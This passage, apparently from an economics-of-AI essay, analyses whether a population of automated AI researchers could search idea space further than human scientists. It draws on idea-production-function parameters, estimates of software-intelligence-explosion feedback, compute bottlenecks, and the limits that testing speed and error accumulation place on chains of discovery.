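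Thorstad argues that good ideas run out because of the problem being studied, so replacing human researchers with artificial ones can't prevent it. He allows a partial exception for the part of the slowdown that occurs because each generation of human researchers has more to learn before it can contribute, since AI systems handle large amounts of knowledge well.

Economists also disagree about whether ideas are running out. Bloom and colleagues estimated φ at −2.1 for the US economy. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, contrast this with a 2023 study by Klüppel and Knott, which put φ between 1.02 and 1.24. Klüppel and Knott also found that research productivity had fallen, but suggested that the cause was how companies organise research. If so, a well-organised AI population might avoid the decline.

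The value of φ greatly affects how far ahead an AI population could get. With λ at 0.75, a million agents working at ten times human speed for a year put in about 9.5 times as much effective effort as the human field in ten years. When φ is −1.4, the value that goes with MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumptions, that effort takes technology to at most 2.5 times the level the human field reaches. When φ is 0, the limit is 9.5 times that level, and when φ is 1 or more, there is no fixed limit. These figures describe the general level of technology, so the best single idea could be much further ahead.

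### Software that increases its own research population

AI research differs from most other research because its results can increase the number of researchers. A more efficient program lets the same computers run more copies, which can look for further improvements. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could plausibly keep speeding up progress even with a fixed amount of hardware.

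It illustrates the argument with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same computer can run two researchers. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, the next two doublings take 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each requires only 1.5 times as many, the next two doublings take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. If that speedup continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so physical limits would have to stop it at some point.

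Progress speeds up if r is above 1, where r is the number of times software doubles in capacity each time the total research effort so far doubles. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, derives the same condition from the idea production function. If the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, r equals λ / (1 − φ). With the economy-wide values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, r would be only about 0.3, so the argument that progress will speed up depends on AI software being an unusually productive field.

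Forethought collects several estimates of r:

- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best use of limited resources
- 1.4 for image recognition, with a likely range from 0.8 to 2.4
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error

It raises its overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out some kinds of improvement, then lowers it to between 0.5 and 2 because a fixed amount of hardware would limit experiments. Within that range, progress could either speed up or slow down.

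Progress could be fast at first even if it is slowing. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, but software still becomes about 30 times as productive within a year.

Computing power is one of the main uncertainties, because past software improvements came while researchers had more and more of it for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested whether extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power. Their results suggest that they could under one model, but that the shortage would hold them back under the other, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced experiments.

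Thorstad doubts that any such process would continue for long. He cites bottlenecks, declining research productivity, physical limits and the small gains that AI has made from better hardware. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. He also thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered.

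He argues against the claim that AI systems will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. The claim that a large population of AI researchers could search more widely than people requires much less. A more efficient program can double the population without making any member more intelligent, so the population can grow even though computing power is only weakly linked to intelligence. But if the value of ideas has a thin tail, that weak link limits how much further the larger population can reach.

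Growth models differ on whether the acceleration would last. Almeida and colleagues used US data to simulate several ways AI could help produce ideas. They found that AI alone may not be enough to speed up idea production indefinitely, and that explosive growth would take a specific and perhaps unlikely combination of parameter values. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress slows if the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly. The paper also shows that better AI researchers can't sustain exponential growth if their number stays fixed.

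*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gets a very different result by including feedback between fields and from the wider economy, where higher output pays for more research. In its simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

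Recent attempts to apply such models to real systems also leave the question open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates that acceleration at Anthropic would be self-sustaining if the move from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised the company's research productivity by 15 percent. The paper stresses that its inputs are very uncertain.

*TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts, discusses a model with a similar threshold. To reach it, research effort would have to rise by about 15 percent for each point on an index of AI capability, and the estimated rise is only about 9 percent. But that estimate leaves out research taste, which helps AI systems learn more from the same experiments. *TasteVal* added its measurements of taste to a forecasting model, and the share of simulations in which better taste alone kept speeding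 up progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. The paper calls these results naive extrapolations. If taste improves this way, it could extend the search for ideas further than extra copies of the AI systems would.

### When accumulated results extend reach

As in Weitzman's model, new results become ingredients, so the idea space grows as a population searches it. In the earlier example, where one triple in a billion is valuable, a million agents find about 530 valuable triples a year. Pairing each of these with all 100,000 original ingredients gives 53 million new candidates, each combining four original ingredients. The agents can screen these candidates in less than an hour, while screening every set of four directly would take them about eight million years.

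The next stage depends on how many more ideas each find leads to. If one new candidate in 50,000 is valuable, each find leads to two more on average, and ten rounds produce over a million new ideas. The agents take about five and a half weeks to screen them all. If only one in 200,000 is valuable, each find leads to half a find on average, and the search stops after about 530 more finds. The human field, which finds one valuable triple every 50 years, hardly gets started in either case.

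These figures leave out the time needed to test each discovery before anyone builds on it. Ten successive rounds of testing take ten days if each test takes a day, but ten years if each takes a year, and a human field could complete as many rounds in those ten years. The AI population would still examine far more candidates in each round, but it could not build a longer chain of discoveries than people could.

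Mistakes accumulate too. If each result has a 95 percent chance of being right, a chain of ten has a 60 percent chance of containing no errors, and a chain of 50 has an 8 percent chance. A fast population without a reliable verifier could build a large body of work on false results.

An AI population is most likely to get further than a large human field does in ten years if three conditions all hold. First, tests are fast enough for the agents to complete more rounds than people could, and accurate enough for later work to rely on the results, as with formal proofs in mathematics. Second, each discovery leads, on average, to more than one other. Third, the agents either divide the work well enough to benefit from their numbers or work fast enough to make up for duplication.

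If people would have taken the same path anyway, an AI population gets to the same results sooner but no further. This is likely when experts already know the next steps and mainly lack the time to carry them out. It also happens when a field has a best possible answer that people could reach within the ten years. If human researchers would find the densest packing of some shape in eight years, an AI population that finds it in a week still can't find a denser one.

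In open-ended fields, whether AI researchers search further than people or only faster can depend on when the comparison ends. A population that does ten years of human work in one year and then stops has only reached the same results sooner. If it keeps up that pace for ten years, it does a century of human work and gets well past what the human field reaches by the same date. People might still have made the same discoveries a few generations later.

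The order of discoveries could make the difference permanent. If an AI population starts with combinations of ideas that people have neglected, it will have different discoveries to build on, and its later work may move further and further from the path people would have taken. If the neglected combinations lead to useful results, the population could reach ideas that a human field would miss even with much more time.
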